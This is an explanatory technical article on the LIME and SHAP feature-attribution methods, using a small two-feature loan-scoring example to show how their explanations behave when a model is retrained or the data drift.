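# LIME and SHAP: Explaining Predictions of Fixed Models, and Their Limits When Models Change

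## Local explanations, fixed models and changing models

LIME and SHAP are methods for explaining individual predictions of machine learning models. Given a trained model and one input, each method assigns every feature of the input a number, called its attribution, for how much that feature raised or lowered the prediction. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME, short for Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced SHAP, short for SHapley Additive exPlanations, as a common framework for six existing methods, including LIME.

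Ribeiro and colleagues illustrate the idea with a model that diagnoses flu. LIME lists the patient's sneezing and headache as evidence for the diagnosis and the absence of fatigue as evidence against it, and a doctor can compare the list with what she knows about flu. In one dataset they cite, the patient's ID correlated heavily with the outcome the model had to predict. A model that relies on the ID does well in testing, but in the clinic the ID does not predict the outcome. An explanation that lists the ID among the reasons reveals this fault, which test accuracy alone does not.

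### Explaining one prediction of one function

For both methods, a model is a function f that takes a list of features x and returns a score f(x). In classification, the score is usually the probability that x belongs to a certain class. When there are several classes, Ribeiro and colleagues explain the score for each class separately. The model can be a formula, a thousand decision trees or a neural network.

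A small invented example will do for most of what follows. A lender records two yes/no features of each applicant: x1 is 1 if the applicant has a steady income and 0 if not, and x2 is 1 if the applicant has low debt and 0 if not. The score estimates the probability that the applicant will repay a loan. The lender's first model, version A, is

f_A(x1, x2) = 0.2 + 0.5·x1 + 0.1·x2

An applicant with a steady income and low debt, written (1,1), scores 0.8.

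Version A is interpretable by design because anyone can read it directly. *Methods Overview*, a chapter of an online book on interpretability, distinguishes models of this kind from those that need a post hoc explanation, which is produced after training. LIME and SHAP are post hoc methods. They are also model-agnostic, which means they need only the model's outputs for inputs the user chooses, without access to its internals. The chapter describes a common procedure for model-agnostic methods, in which the user samples some data, alters them, collects the model's predictions for the altered data and aggregates the results. Model-specific methods instead use the structure of one family of models, such as the branches of a decision tree.

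The remaining distinction is between local and global explanations. A local explanation covers one prediction, such as why this applicant scored 0.8. A global explanation describes how the model behaves overall, for example that income counts for more than debt in version A. Neither can replace the other, because a feature that matters a great deal across the whole population may be irrelevant to one applicant, as Ribeiro and colleagues point out, and the reverse can also happen. *Explainability and Interpretability in Concept and Data Drift* (Pelosi, Cacciagrano and Piangerelli, 2025), a review of explanation under changing data, adds that global summaries can hide patterns that hold only for a minority, since they average over everyone, while a local explanation does not show how the model behaves elsewhere.

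LIME and SHAP both give local explanations, though users often combine many SHAP explanations into a global picture. *Methods Overview* warns that an attribution from either method is itself a kind of model, or at least a complicated estimate, built on top of the model it explains. The chapter therefore regards attributions as less suitable for justifying high-stakes decisions than methods that simply vary a feature and report the raw predictions.

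### From one model to a series of versions

In batch training, the classical way to build a model, the developer collects a fixed dataset, trains the model on all of it and deploys it. Many organisations then retrain from scratch at intervals, say every month, on a newer dataset. In incremental learning, the algorithm instead adjusts the existing model after each new observation or small batch, and the strictest variants discard each observation straight afterwards.

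Incremental learning is common in research on data streams, where observations keep arriving with no known end, but streams do not require it. Read and Žliobaitė (2022), in *Learning from Data Streams*, define a stream as a mode of access to data and treat the choice of learning method as a separate matter. They informally surveyed contacts in banking, finance, energy and medicine, and they criticise the research literature for treating incremental learning as compulsory and the storage of old data as taboo. They also note that the labels needed for training always arrive later than the predictions. A lender, for example, may wait years to find out whether a borrower repays.

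Here, a model version is the fixed function that a model computes between two updates. Monthly retraining yields up to twelve versions a year, while a model that learns from every observation can yield a new version with each one. An update that changes the model's parameters but not its function does not create a new version. For example, an update may rearrange the inside of a decision tree without changing any score, which leaves no change in the predictions to explain.

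Suppose that the lender retrains and obtains version B:

f_B(x1, x2) = 0.2 + 0.1·x1 + 0.1·x2 + 0.4·x1·x2

The last term is an interaction that adds 0.4 only when the applicant has both a steady income and low debt. Two yes/no features give four kinds of applicant, so a table can list every output of both versions.

| Steady income (x1) | Low debt (x2) | Score, version A | Score, version B |
|---|---|---|---|
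| 0 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.8 | 0.8 |

Only one row differs. The prediction for an applicant with a steady income and high debt falls from 0.7 to 0.3. If the lender approves loans for predictions above 0.5, that applicant used to get a loan and now does not.

The applicant (1,1) scores 0.8 under both versions, so she could not tell from her score alone that the effect of taking on more debt has changed. Under version A, more debt would lower her score to 0.7, still well above the threshold. Under version B, it would lower her score to 0.3. Losing her steady income would lower her score to 0.3 under either version.

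### Drift in the data

A new version is a change in the model. Concept drift is a change in the world that supplies the data, or more exactly in the probability distribution that generates them. Write P_t(X, Y) for the joint distribution of features X and outcomes Y at time t. Concept drift has occurred between two times if this distribution differs between them. The distribution splits into two factors,

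P_t(X, Y) = P_t(Y | X) · P_t(X)

and either can move. Haug, Zürn and colleagues (2022), in *Change Detection for Local Explainability in Evolving Data Streams*, call a change in P(Y | X) real drift and a change in P(X) virtual drift. If the lender starts to attract more applicants without a steady income, while each of the four groups goes on repaying at its old rate, the drift is virtual. If a rise in interest rates pushes repayment among people with steady incomes and high debts down from 70% to 30%, the drift is real, and version B is then the right response to it.

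Researchers use the terms for drift inconsistently. *One or Two Things We know about Concept Drift* (2023) notes that some call virtual drift "data drift" and keep "concept drift" for real drift. Pelosi and colleagues follow that usage. Read and Žliobaitė define real drift by the distribution of the features given the outcome, P(X | Y). Here, "concept drift" covers both virtual and real drift, and "real drift" always means a change in the distribution of the outcome given the features, P(Y | X).

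Drift also varies in its timing. Pelosi and colleagues distinguish sudden drift; gradual drift, in which the old and new patterns coexist for a while; incremental drift, in which one pattern turns into another by small steps; and recurrent drift, in which the data alternate between patterns. Read and Žliobaitė would not count all recurrent drift as drift, because they require drift to be unforeseeable. Under their definition, warmer weather every summer is part of the concept.

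A fraud dataset shows that virtual drift can be clear even when a test finds no real drift. Ozechi (2026), in *Does Explainability Survive Data Drift?*, compared card transactions from an early training period with four later windows of 59,054 transactions each. Between 202 and 264 of the 376 features had shifted significantly, depending on the window. To look for real drift, Ozechi trained classifiers to tell early transactions from later ones, first from the features alone and then from the features together with the fraud label. If the link between features and fraud had changed, adding the label would have improved accuracy, but accuracy stayed between 0.68 and 0.70 either way. This result does not prove that there was no real drift.

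Drift and model updates do not have to coincide. A lender can leave version A in place for years while the applicants change, and any given applicant will still get the same score as before. A lender can also retrain without drift, simply because more data have come in. Even virtual drift, which leaves the best possible decision boundary unchanged, can move the boundary that a model learns. Haug and colleagues showed this on synthetic data with logistic regression, which separates two classes with a straight line. They shifted only the inputs of one class and continued training, and the line moved, probably because a straight line cannot fit well everywhere and training fits it best where the data are dense.

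### The claim about static models

Researchers who work on data streams have concluded that LIME and SHAP work only for static models, and that the user has to start a new explanation from scratch each time the model changes. Haug and colleagues describe the underlying assumption that attribution methods are meant for a model that has finished training and will not change. They give the example of a credit applicant whose explanation should still be meaningful after the lender updates the model with new customer data. Stefanowski (2026), in *Challenges in Evaluating Explanation Methods for Static and Evolving Data*, extends the point to most explanation methods and warns that in a changing system their output can become stale, inconsistent over time and misleading. Pelosi and colleagues make the same assumption in a research question about how people adapt methods "designed for static models"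 to online learning. This repetition is weak evidence for the limitation, because both Stefanowski and Pelosi and colleagues assume it without testing it on LIME or SHAP.

The claim also runs together two complaints that need different evidence.

LIME and SHAP have no rule for updating an explanation when the model changes. Lundberg and Lee write the attribution of feature i as φ_i(f, x), where f is the model and x is the input. LIME likewise takes a model, an input and a few settings. Neither method takes an earlier explanation as input, so when version B replaces version A, the user has to query B and compute its explanations from scratch.

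A user can apply LIME or SHAP to a new version of a model as soon as it appears, and Ribeiro and colleagues listed the ability to explain future classifiers among the advantages of a model-agnostic method. The difficulty lies in the amount of computation and in knowing when to update the explanations. Computing a second explanation for a single applicant takes little work, but Haug and colleagues consider it typically infeasible to recompute every past attribution across a whole customer base when the model changes at every time step. Much of that recomputation would also be unnecessary, because a small update often changes only part of the model.

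The lack of an update rule also does not seem inevitable. A counterfactual explanation, which describes the smallest change to an input that would reverse the decision, can likewise become invalid without warning when the model changes. *Counterfactual Explanations Under Concept Drift* (Kostrzewa, Stefanowski and Zięba, 2026) proposes a way to repair existing counterfactuals instead of generating new ones. In the paper's experiments, the repaired counterfactuals stayed valid with less computation than repeated regeneration required. The experiments used synthetic streams, and a counterfactual differs from an attribution, so the result does not carry over to LIME or SHAP. It does show that some local explanations can be repaired rather than regenerated.

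The other complaint is that the methods do not describe the change itself. An explanation of version B does not show what the update altered, or what happened in the data to cause the update. Users can put two explanations side by side. Ribeiro and colleagues did so in 2016 with two competing text classifiers, to help people choose between them, and Lundberg and Lee define one of SHAP's conditions by comparing two models. But users have to make the comparison themselves, and neither method includes a rule for how large a difference must be to be meaningful. Stefanowski finds that attempts to rerun static methods at successive points in time are still limited in explaining how and why a system's behaviour changes.

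Some researchers prefer to avoid the problem by choosing models that people can read directly and that change less often. *Evaluating the Efficacy of Instance Incremental vs. Batch Learning in Delayed Label* (2024) supports that preference for fraud detection. It found that interpretable models updated in batches predicted better than those updated after every observation. This is little help to a lender that already depends on a black-box model.

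Progress on one complaint does not necessarily help with the other. Suppose a fast update rule could turn the explanation of version A into the explanation of version B with no extra computation. The applicant with a steady income and low debt would then have an up-to-date explanation of her 0.8, but she might still not know that her low debt had gone from a minor advantage to a condition of getting the loan. A lender could compute a full explanation of each version and compare them, which might reveal the change but would save no computation.

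## How LIME explains one prediction

LIME explains a model's prediction for a single input by fitting a simpler model that approximates the original near that input. This surrogate model is usually linear, so its coefficients can serve as attributions. A linear model with ten coefficients would approximate a neural network poorly across all possible inputs, but it may do so reasonably well for inputs that closely resemble the one being explained.

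### The algorithm

A model's features may mean nothing to the person reading the explanation. Many text classifiers, for example, turn each word into a long list of numbers. LIME therefore first describes the input in terms that people understand, which Ribeiro and colleagues call its interpretable representation. A text is represented by the set of words it contains, and an image by a set of patches. A mask is a list with a 1 for each word or patch that is kept and a 0 for each one treated as absent. The mask for the unaltered input is all ones.

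LIME draws many masks at random. For each mask, it builds the matching input, such as the original text with some words deleted, and queries the model for a score. It gives more weight to altered inputs that are closer to the original. It then chooses K components, where K is small enough for a person to read, say ten. It chooses them with the lasso, a form of regression that penalises large coefficients and drives many of them to exactly zero. Finally, it fits a linear model to the scores by weighted least squares, using only those K components.

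Ribeiro and colleagues write the whole procedure as one optimisation problem:

ξ(x) = argmin over g in G of [ L(f, g, π_x) + Ω(g) ]

Here f is the explained model and x is the explained input. G is the family of permitted surrogates, and g is one of them. L is the local loss, which measures how badly g imitates f near x, and Ω(g) is a penalty for complexity. The result, ξ(x), is the surrogate with the lowest total. For linear surrogates the loss is

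L(f, g, π_x) = Σ π_x(z) · (f(z) − g(z′))²

The sum runs over all the sampled masks. Each mask z′ has a matching altered input z, so f(z) is the model's score and g(z′) is the surrogate's. The surrogate is g(z′) = w·z′, where w is the list of coefficients, and the software adds an intercept. The proximity weight is

π_x(z) = exp(−D(x, z)² / σ²)

where D is a distance and σ, the bandwidth, sets how quickly the weight falls as z moves away from x. The penalty Ω(g) is infinite if g has more than K non-zero coefficients and zero otherwise. An exact search for the best K components would take too long, so the lasso step is an approximation. Kernel SHAP, a version of SHAP, solves almost the same regression with weights chosen to yield Shapley values.

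The time LIME takes to explain a prediction depends on the number of samples and the speed of the model, not on the size of the training data. In 2016, Ribeiro and colleagues needed under three seconds on a laptop to explain a prediction of a random forest with 1,000 decision trees, using 5,000 samples, but about ten minutes to explain one prediction of an image network. In *Causal Explanations of Process Monitor Predictions*, Yaacov, Blake and Chockler (2026) ran LIME on neural networks that predict the outcome of business processes from event logs. One explanation took between 0.06 and 29 seconds on average, depending on the dataset.

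Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge two weaknesses in this design. If the model is strongly non-linear even close to x, no linear surrogate will be faithful to it. The interpretable representation may also be too limited to describe what the model does. For example, a model that labels sepia-toned photographs as "retro" responds to the tone of the whole image, which an explanation in terms of patches cannot show.

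### Text, images and tables

The steps are the same for every kind of data, but the software defines a component, its absence and the distance differently for each.

For text, LIME creates samples by deleting words from the original. *An Analysis of LIME for Text Data* (Mardaoui and Garreau, 2020) describes the default version, which draws 5,000 samples. For each sample, LIME randomly picks how many distinct words to remove, then which ones, and deletes every occurrence of each. A sample's weight depends only on the number of distinct words removed, so deleting only "the" from a review gives the same weight as deleting only "terrible".

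For images, a segmentation algorithm divides the picture into patches of similar pixels, called superpixels, and LIME then hides some of them behind a uniform colour. The choice of segmentation can determine what an explanation reveals. In *When Superpixels Fail on Documents*, Telnoff, Boros and colleagues (2026) compared segmentations on the same classifier of scanned documents, many of which carry an identification code that reveals their class. When the patches were boxes drawn around pieces of text, LIME ranked the code as the most important region in 15 of 60 documents. With SLIC, a common superpixel algorithm, the code was among the top five regions in only five of those 15. In the other ten, its average rank was about 39, probably because SLIC had merged the small code with the background around it.

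Tabular data needs more preparation because it is not obvious what it would mean for an applicant's income to be absent. *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME* (Garreau and von Luxburg, 2020) describes how the software handles numerical features. It divides each feature into four bins that hold equal shares of a reference dataset, usually the training data. To create a sample, it picks a bin at random for each feature and then draws a value from within that bin. The mask has a 1 for a feature if the sampled value falls in the same bin as the value in the input being explained, and a 0 otherwise. The resulting attribution applies to a range, such as "income between 20,000 and 35,000".

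With LIME, two applicants who fall into the same bins on every feature get the same explanation, apart from sampling noise, even if the model gives them different scores. LIME also samples each feature independently, so it may query the model about combinations that hardly ever occur, such as a very low income with a very large mortgage. The explanation also depends on the reference data, so it can change when a lender recomputes the bins from this year's applicants, even if the model stays the same.

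### The two loan models

The loan example needs no sampling, because two features allow only four masks. If absence means that a feature switches to 0, then for the applicant with a steady income and low debt, (1,1), the mask (1,0) produces an applicant with a steady income and high debt.

Version A is linear, so the surrogate reproduces it exactly. Whatever weights LIME uses, the coefficients are 0.5 for steady income and 0.1 for low debt, and the intercept is 0.2.

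Version B contains an interaction, which no linear surrogate can reproduce. With equal weights for all four masks, the coefficient for steady income is the average score with it minus the average score without it:

(0.8 + 0.3)/2 − (0.3 + 0.2)/2 = 0.55 − 0.25 = 0.30

Low debt also gets 0.30, by symmetry, and the intercept is 0.10. The surrogate's score for the applicant is therefore 0.10 + 0.30 + 0.30 = 0.70, whereas the model's is 0.80.

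Now suppose LIME halves a mask's weight for each feature the mask removes, so the four masks have weights 1, 1/2, 1/2 and 1/4. Both coefficients rise to 0.367, the intercept falls to 0.022, and the surrogate's score becomes 0.756.

| Mask | Version A | Version B | Surrogate for B, equal weights | Surrogate for B, halved weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1,1) | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.70 | 0.756 |
| (1,0) | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.40 | 0.389 |
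| (0,1) | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.40 | 0.389 |
| (0,0) | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.10 | 0.022 |

More generally, if each removed feature multiplies the weight by r, both coefficients equal 0.1 + 0.4/(1 + r). As r approaches zero, they approach 0.5, the amount the applicant's score would fall if she lost either feature. Any value from 0.30 to just under 0.5 is therefore a correct LIME attribution for version B, depending on the neighbourhood. A reader who takes 0.30 as the effect of losing a steady income will underestimate it. The coefficients and intercept also don't have to add up to the model's score.

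The choice of neighbourhood also affects explanations in practice. Mardaoui and Garreau explained a model's prediction for a restaurant review and found that the word "came" counted against the prediction at a small bandwidth but for it at a larger one. They knew of no principled way to choose the bandwidth. The default bandwidth for tabular data is also less local than the method's name suggests. Garreau and von Luxburg give it as √(0.75d) for d features. Under their weighting formula, a sample that differs from the explained input in every bin still gets about half the weight of a sample that matches it in every bin.

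### The original experiments

Ribeiro and colleagues first tested LIME on models whose important features they already knew. They trained decision trees and logistic regressions on two collections of 2,000 product reviews, one of books and one of DVDs, and limited each model to using at most ten words for any review. LIME recovered more than 90% of those words on average from the models' outputs alone, for both kinds of model and both collections. This is good evidence that LIME works for simple models, but it does not show how faithful LIME is to complicated models, whose important words are not known.

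A second simulation tested whether explanations help a user choose the better of two models. Ribeiro and colleagues added ten artificial features that were informative in the training and validation data but useless in the test data. They trained pairs of random forests whose validation accuracy differed by no more than 0.1 percentage points but whose test accuracy differed by at least 5 points. A simulated user distrusted any artificial feature that appeared in the explanations and chose the forest with fewer predictions that depended on such features. Over 800 runs, the simulated user chose the better forest more often with LIME's explanations than with those from a simpler method that removes the most influential words one at a time. LIME did best with submodular pick, which selects a few explanations that together cover as many important features as possible.

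People were then asked the same question about two classifiers that told texts about Christianity from texts about atheism. One was trained on raw posts from old internet newsgroups, and the other on a cleaned version that left out many words that would not help on other texts, such as those in email headers. The classifier trained on raw posts was more accurate on held-out newsgroup posts, 94.0% to 88.6%, but less accurate on a new collection of web pages about the two subjects, 57.3% to 69.0%. Choosing by held-out accuracy, the usual test, would therefore have selected the classifier that did worse on the web pages.

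Ribeiro and colleagues recruited people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid tasks. They tested four ways of producing and selecting explanations, with 100 participants for each. The participants knew something about religion but were not experts in machine learning. They saw explanations from both classifiers side by side for up to six documents, with no more than six words per explanation, and had to say which classifier would do better in the real world. Most chose correctly under all four conditions, and LIME with submodular pick gave the best results. LIME was therefore used to compare models from the beginning, although both models here were finished classifiers.

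Another experiment was closer to a series of model versions. Ten participants looked at explanations of the raw classifier and marked words that it should not use. Ribeiro and colleagues retrained the classifier once for each participant, without the marked words, and showed explanations of each new classifier to five more people. A further round produced 250 classifiers. Accuracy on the web pages improved considerably, and each path of retrainings took about 11 minutes of human work. The experimenters ran LIME again after every retraining. Because the text classifiers were small and each person saw ten documents, the experimenters had little reason to look for a method that needed less computation.

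The best-known experiment used a deliberately bad image classifier. Its 20 training photographs showed wolves only against snow and huskies only without it, so it learned to recognise snow. Of 27 graduate students who had taken a course in machine learning, ten trusted the classifier after seeing ten of its predictions, two of them wrong. Only three still trusted it after seeing LIME's explanations. The number who mentioned snow as a feature the classifier might be using rose from 12 to 25. No control group looked at the photographs a second time without explanations, so some of this change may have come from the second look, though it is very unlikely that all of it did.

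### Why repeated runs differ

A document with 30 distinct words has more than a billion possible masks, and LIME samples a few thousand of them. Another run on the same model and input draws different masks, so it can give different coefficients.

Version B shows how much the coefficients can vary between runs when there are very few samples. If one run draws only the masks (1,1), (1,0) and (0,0), a linear surrogate fits the three scores perfectly, with a coefficient of 0.1 for steady income and 0.5 for low debt. If another run draws (0,1) instead of (1,0), the coefficients swap. They then match those of version A exactly, so a lender who compared this explanation with version A's would conclude that the model had not changed. For version A, any three masks give the same coefficients. This kind of sampling noise comes from the part of the model that the surrogate cannot fit.

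Zhang, Song and colleagues published an early study of the problem, *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019). They generated data with eight features and used a decision tree to divide the data into six regions, with a different set of three features deciding the outcome in each. They trained a random forest on these data and ran LIME 100 times on one point from each region, recording the top three features each time. The selected features varied between runs. In several regions, LIME also tended to select the features that separate the regions and miss those that mattered inside the region. For one point, LIME found the locally important features once Zhang and colleagues sampled ten times closer to it.

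More samples reduce the random variation between runs, but they do not correct a neighbourhood that is too wide. The variation is also sometimes small. Zhang and colleagues trained a forest on data about criminal defendants to imitate a commercial risk score, and 50 LIME runs per defendant selected nearly the same features every time.

Telnoff and colleagues recently found the same unevenness when they ran LIME repeatedly on the same scanned documents. They computed the rank correlation between the attributions, where 1 means that every run puts the regions in the same order. The average was 0.432 with a superpixel algorithm called Quickshift, 0.792 with SLIC and 0.975 with a plain grid of 16 rectangles. The main reason is probably the number of regions, since a surrogate with fewer coefficients takes fewer samples to estimate reliably. Very fine grids combined with text boxes did worse than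 SLIC.

Results on photographs were more reassuring. *Inpainting Insights* (2026) reports ten runs of LIME on each of 100 images, with the superpixels held fixed. Agreement on the ranking of the top ten superpixels averaged 0.889 on a scale from 0 to 1. This score is not directly comparable with a rank correlation over all regions.

Yaacov and colleagues repeated each explanation with ten random seeds on 22 event-log datasets. They reduced each explanation to the smallest set of top-ranked events that sufficed for the prediction, then measured how similar these sets were across runs. For the neural networks, LIME's stability ranged from 0.28 to 0.96 across datasets and tended to be lower where event sequences were longer. LIME's stability for the neural network on a dataset only roughly predicted its stability for a model made of decision trees, with a rank correlation of about 0.43. Users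 therefore have to check LIME's stability for their own model and data.

LIME also tends to be less stable than SHAP. In *Measuring Explainer Stability via Attribution Separability*, Conti, Parafita and Brando (2026) ran both methods 50 times on 50 instances from each of four tabular datasets, with the same number of samples. They counted how many of the top-ranked features kept clearly separate attributions across the runs. For a random forest, SHAP did at least as well as LIME on 74% to 100% of the instances, depending on the dataset.

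In theory, taking more samples can solve the random part of the problem. Garreau and von Luxburg proved that as the number of samples grows, the coefficients settle around fixed values that depend only on the model, the input and LIME's settings, and they advise users to take as many samples as they can. Mardaoui and Garreau proved a similar result for text. However, the number of samples these proofs require rises steeply with the number of features and becomes impractical for small bandwidths, which make an explanation truly local.

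Stable coefficients can still describe the model badly. With the 16-rectangle grid, Telnoff and colleagues got almost identical rankings from run to run, but the surrogate accounted for only about half the variation in the classifier's scores.

### What a stored explanation contains

Suppose the lender files the LIME explanation of each decision. A typical record would list up to K features with their coefficients, and perhaps the intercept and a measure of how well the surrogate fitted. For the applicant (1,1) under version A, the record would show coefficients of 0.5 for steady income and 0.1 for low debt, an intercept of 0.2 and a perfect fit.

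When version B replaces version A, this record cannot show whether the explanation is still correct. The applicant's score is still 0.8, so checking the old surrogate against her new score would reveal no error. The score that changed is the one for a steady income with high debt, which LIME queried when it made the explanation but did not keep in the result. Even a complete log of the old queries would not help, because it would contain only version A's scores.

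The masks and their weights do not depend on the model, so a lender who had saved them could put the same altered applicants through version B and fit a new surrogate. This would avoid drawing new samples and prevent different draws from producing a false difference between the versions. But the lender would have to repeat every model query, and querying usually takes the most computation. The lender would also have to choose the K features again, because a feature that the lasso discarded under version A may matter under version B.

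Garreau and von Luxburg proved a limit on how much a LIME explanation of tabular data can change when the model changes. If two models never differ by more than some amount on any input in the sampled range, then, ignoring sampling noise, the distance between their lists of coefficients is at most a constant times that amount. With ten features, four bins per feature and the default bandwidth, the constant is about 14. An update that changes no score by more than 0.01 could then move the coefficients by a total distance of up to 0.14, which may be enough to reorder the features. To use the limit, the lender must know the largest difference between the two versions over all possible applicants. In the loan example, that difference is 0.4, and it occurs for a different applicant from the one whose explanation is on file.

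## How SHAP explains one prediction

With LIME, the attributions depend on how the user defines the neighbourhood, and they need not add up to the model's score. SHAP divides each prediction among the features by a fixed rule, the Shapley value, so the shares always add up. The mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed this rule in 1953 for dividing a group's earnings among its members. The user must still decide what to count as the model's output when some features are absent.

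### The Shapley value

*Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (Chen, Covert and colleagues, 2022) explains Shapley's rule using the example of a company whose profit depends on which employees come to work. An employee may add a lot to the profit when a certain colleague is there and little otherwise. The rule amounts to imagining that the employees arrive one at a time and crediting each with the change in profit when she arrives. Her share is the average of this credit over every possible order of arrival.

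In a model, features take the place of employees. Let F be the set of all M features, and write v(S) for the model's output when only the features in the set S are present. The function v is called the value function. The Shapley value of feature i is

φ_i = Σ [ |S|! · (M − |S| − 1)! / M! ] · [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

where the sum runs over every set S that does not contain i, and |S| is the number of features in S. The second bracket is the feature's marginal contribution to S. The first is the probability that exactly the features in S come before i in a random order. With three features, for example, i comes first with probability 1/3, last with probability 1/3, and just after one particular feature with probability 1/6.

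Most models cannot run with a feature missing, so SHAP fills in missing features with values from background data, such as a sample of past applicants, and averages the model's outputs. When every feature is missing, the result is the base value, v(∅), which is the model's average output on the background data.

For the loan example, let the background be a single reference applicant, (0,0), who has no steady income and high debt. Both versions give this applicant 0.2, so the base value is 0.2. The applicant (1,1) has two features, which can be added in two orders.

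| Order of arrival | A: steady income | A: low debt | B: steady income | B: low debt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income, then debt | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Debt, then income | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Average (Shapley value) | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.3 |

Under both versions, the attributions sum to 0.6, and adding the base value of 0.2 gives the applicant's score of 0.8. LIME with equal weights also gave 0.3 and 0.3 for version B, but its total was below the score.

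As with LIME, the attribution of 0.3 understates how far the applicant's score would fall if she lost her steady income. It would fall by 0.5, but the Shapley value splits the 0.4 from version B's interaction equally between the two features. A stored SHAP explanation can also go out of date unnoticed, as a LIME one can, because version A's attributions still add up to her score under version B.

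### The conditions behind the rule

Lundberg and Lee justify the Shapley value by three conditions it satisfies. They impose these conditions on explanations whose surrogate model is a constant φ_0 plus one number φ_i for each feature that is present, a family that includes LIME.

- Local accuracy: the constant and the attributions add up to the model's score f(x).
- Missingness: a feature that is already absent from the explained input gets an attribution of zero.
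- Consistency: if a model changes so that a feature's marginal contribution rises or stays the same for every set of other features, the feature's attribution does not fall.

Their theorem is that, for a given value function, only the Shapley values satisfy all three. They base it on a 1985 result by the economist H. Peyton Young, which also requires symmetry, meaning that two features with the same contribution to every set must get the same attribution. Lundberg and Lee claimed that symmetry was redundant in their setting.

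That claim is wrong. Van Batenburg's (2025) bachelor's thesis, *Mathematically rigorous proofs for Shapley explanations*, gives a counterexample, and the loan example provides another. Suppose the rule is always to add income first and debt second. For version B, this gives income 0.1 and debt 0.5. These attributions add up correctly, and they satisfy consistency because each is one of the marginal contributions that consistency compares. But they violate symmetry, because income and debt play identical roles in version B and receive different values. If symmetry is also required, the Shapley values are the only solution, as van Batenburg proves in full. The correction does not change the formula or any SHAP value. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, a survey of attribution methods, still repeat the theorem without symmetry.

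Consistency compares two models, so it applies directly to versions A and B. Without a steady income, low debt adds 0.1 under both versions. With a steady income, it adds 0.1 under A and 0.5 under B. The contribution of low debt doesn't fall in either case from A to B, so its attribution cannot fall, and it rises from 0.1 to 0.3. By the same argument in reverse, the attribution of steady income cannot rise.

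This condition matters because some methods violate it. In *Explainable AI for Trees*, Lundberg, Erion and colleagues (2019) examined an older method for decision trees that follows the path from the root to a leaf and credits each feature with the change in expected output along the way. They showed that altering a tree so that a feature clearly matters more can reduce the attribution this method gives it. A developer who used the method to compare two versions of a model could therefore conclude that a feature had become less important when it had become more important.

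But consistency can't be used to update an explanation. It gives the direction of a change but not its size, and it doesn't apply when a feature's contribution rises for some sets and falls for others. To check whether it applies, the lender needs the contributions under version B, which are enough to calculate the new Shapley values directly.

### Kernel SHAP

Lundberg and Lee showed that a regression much like LIME's also produces the Shapley values. Kernel SHAP, their model-agnostic method, chooses φ_0 and the attributions to minimise

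Σ k(|S|) · ( v(S) − φ_0 − Σ_{i in S} φ_i )²

over all sets S, with the weights

k(s) = (M − 1) / [ C(M, s) · s · (M − s) ]

where C(M, s) is the number of different sets of s features. The denominator is zero when s is 0 or M, so the empty set and the full set get infinite weight. In practice this means that the surrogate must match the model exactly in those two cases: φ_0 = v(∅), and the constant and attributions together must equal f(x). Local accuracy is therefore a constraint on the regression.

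The weights for the remaining sets simplify to 1 / [M · C(M − 2, s − 1)]. To find the minimum, set the derivative with respect to each attribution equal to the same constant, as the constraint on their total requires, and subtract the equation for feature j from the equation for feature i. Sets that contain both features or neither cancel out. What remains is

φ_i − φ_j = [1 / (M − 1)] · Σ [ v(T ∪ {i}) − v(T ∪ {j}) ] / C(M − 2, |T|)

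where T runs over the sets that contain neither i nor j. The right-hand side compares adding i with adding j, averages the comparison over all sets T of the same size, and then averages over sizes. Subtracting the Shapley formula for j from the formula for i gives the same expression. Since the regression and the Shapley formula agree on every difference between attributions and on their total, they agree on every attribution.

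In the loan example, T can only be the empty set. For version A, the two attributions differ by 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4 and add up to 0.6, so they are 0.5 and 0.1. For version B, they differ by 0.3 − 0.3 = 0, so both are 0.3.

Kernel SHAP differs from LIME mainly in how it weights masks. LIME gives the most weight to masks that keep nearly all the features, while Kernel SHAP gives high weight both to those and to masks that keep very few. With ten features, a mask that keeps one feature has the same weight as a mask that keeps nine, and 70 times the weight of a mask that keeps five. Masks that keep very few features show what a feature does almost alone, and masks that keep nearly all of them show what it does when almost everything else is present. Kernel SHAP has no bandwidth to choose and no penalty on the number of features. It is also less local than LIME, because inputs that keep hardly any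 of the original features help determine the result.

The full regression needs every mask, which is impractical with many features, so Kernel SHAP samples masks instead. Repeated runs can therefore differ, as with LIME. Chen and colleagues compared sampling methods on three datasets against exact Shapley values. On the datasets with 10 and 79 features, a version of Kernel SHAP that pairs each mask with its opposite came closest to the exact values for a given number of samples. On the dataset with 280 features, methods that concentrate on features with variable contributions did better, probably because many of the other features contributed almost nothing.

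Sampling has become more efficient since then. *shapr* (Jullum, Olsen and colleagues, 2025) describes a software package that combines paired masks with corrected weights. In the experiments it cites, this combination matched the accuracy of standard Kernel SHAP with 5% to 50% of the masks.

They also write the regression's solution as φ = R·v, where v is the list of outputs for all masks and R is a matrix that depends only on the masks and their weights. A lender could therefore calculate R once and use it for every applicant and every model version. As with saved LIME masks, though, the lender would still have to query each new version to fill in v. FastSHAP, another method that Chen and colleagues describe, trains a second model to produce Shapley values in a single step. The second model learns to explain only one version, so an update may make it obsolete.

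### Tree SHAP

For models made of decision trees, Lundberg and colleagues found a way to calculate Shapley values exactly without going through every mask. A tree outputs the value stored at the leaf an input reaches, so the calculation can treat each leaf separately and add up the results. Each leaf's contribution depends only on the features tested on the path to it, and there are usually few of these.

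Version B makes a tree with four leaves, one for each kind of applicant. With (0,0) as background, only the mask that keeps both features reaches the leaf worth 0.8, so that leaf contributes 0.4 to each feature. Only the mask that keeps income alone reaches the leaf for a steady income and high debt, worth 0.3. That leaf contributes 0.15 to income and −0.15 to debt, because adding low debt moves the applicant to a different leaf. The leaf for no steady income and low debt contributes −0.15 to income and 0.15 to debt, and the leaf for applicants with neither, worth 0.2, contributes −0.1 to each. The total for income is 0.4 + 0.15 − 0.15 − 0.1 = 0.3, and debt has the same total.

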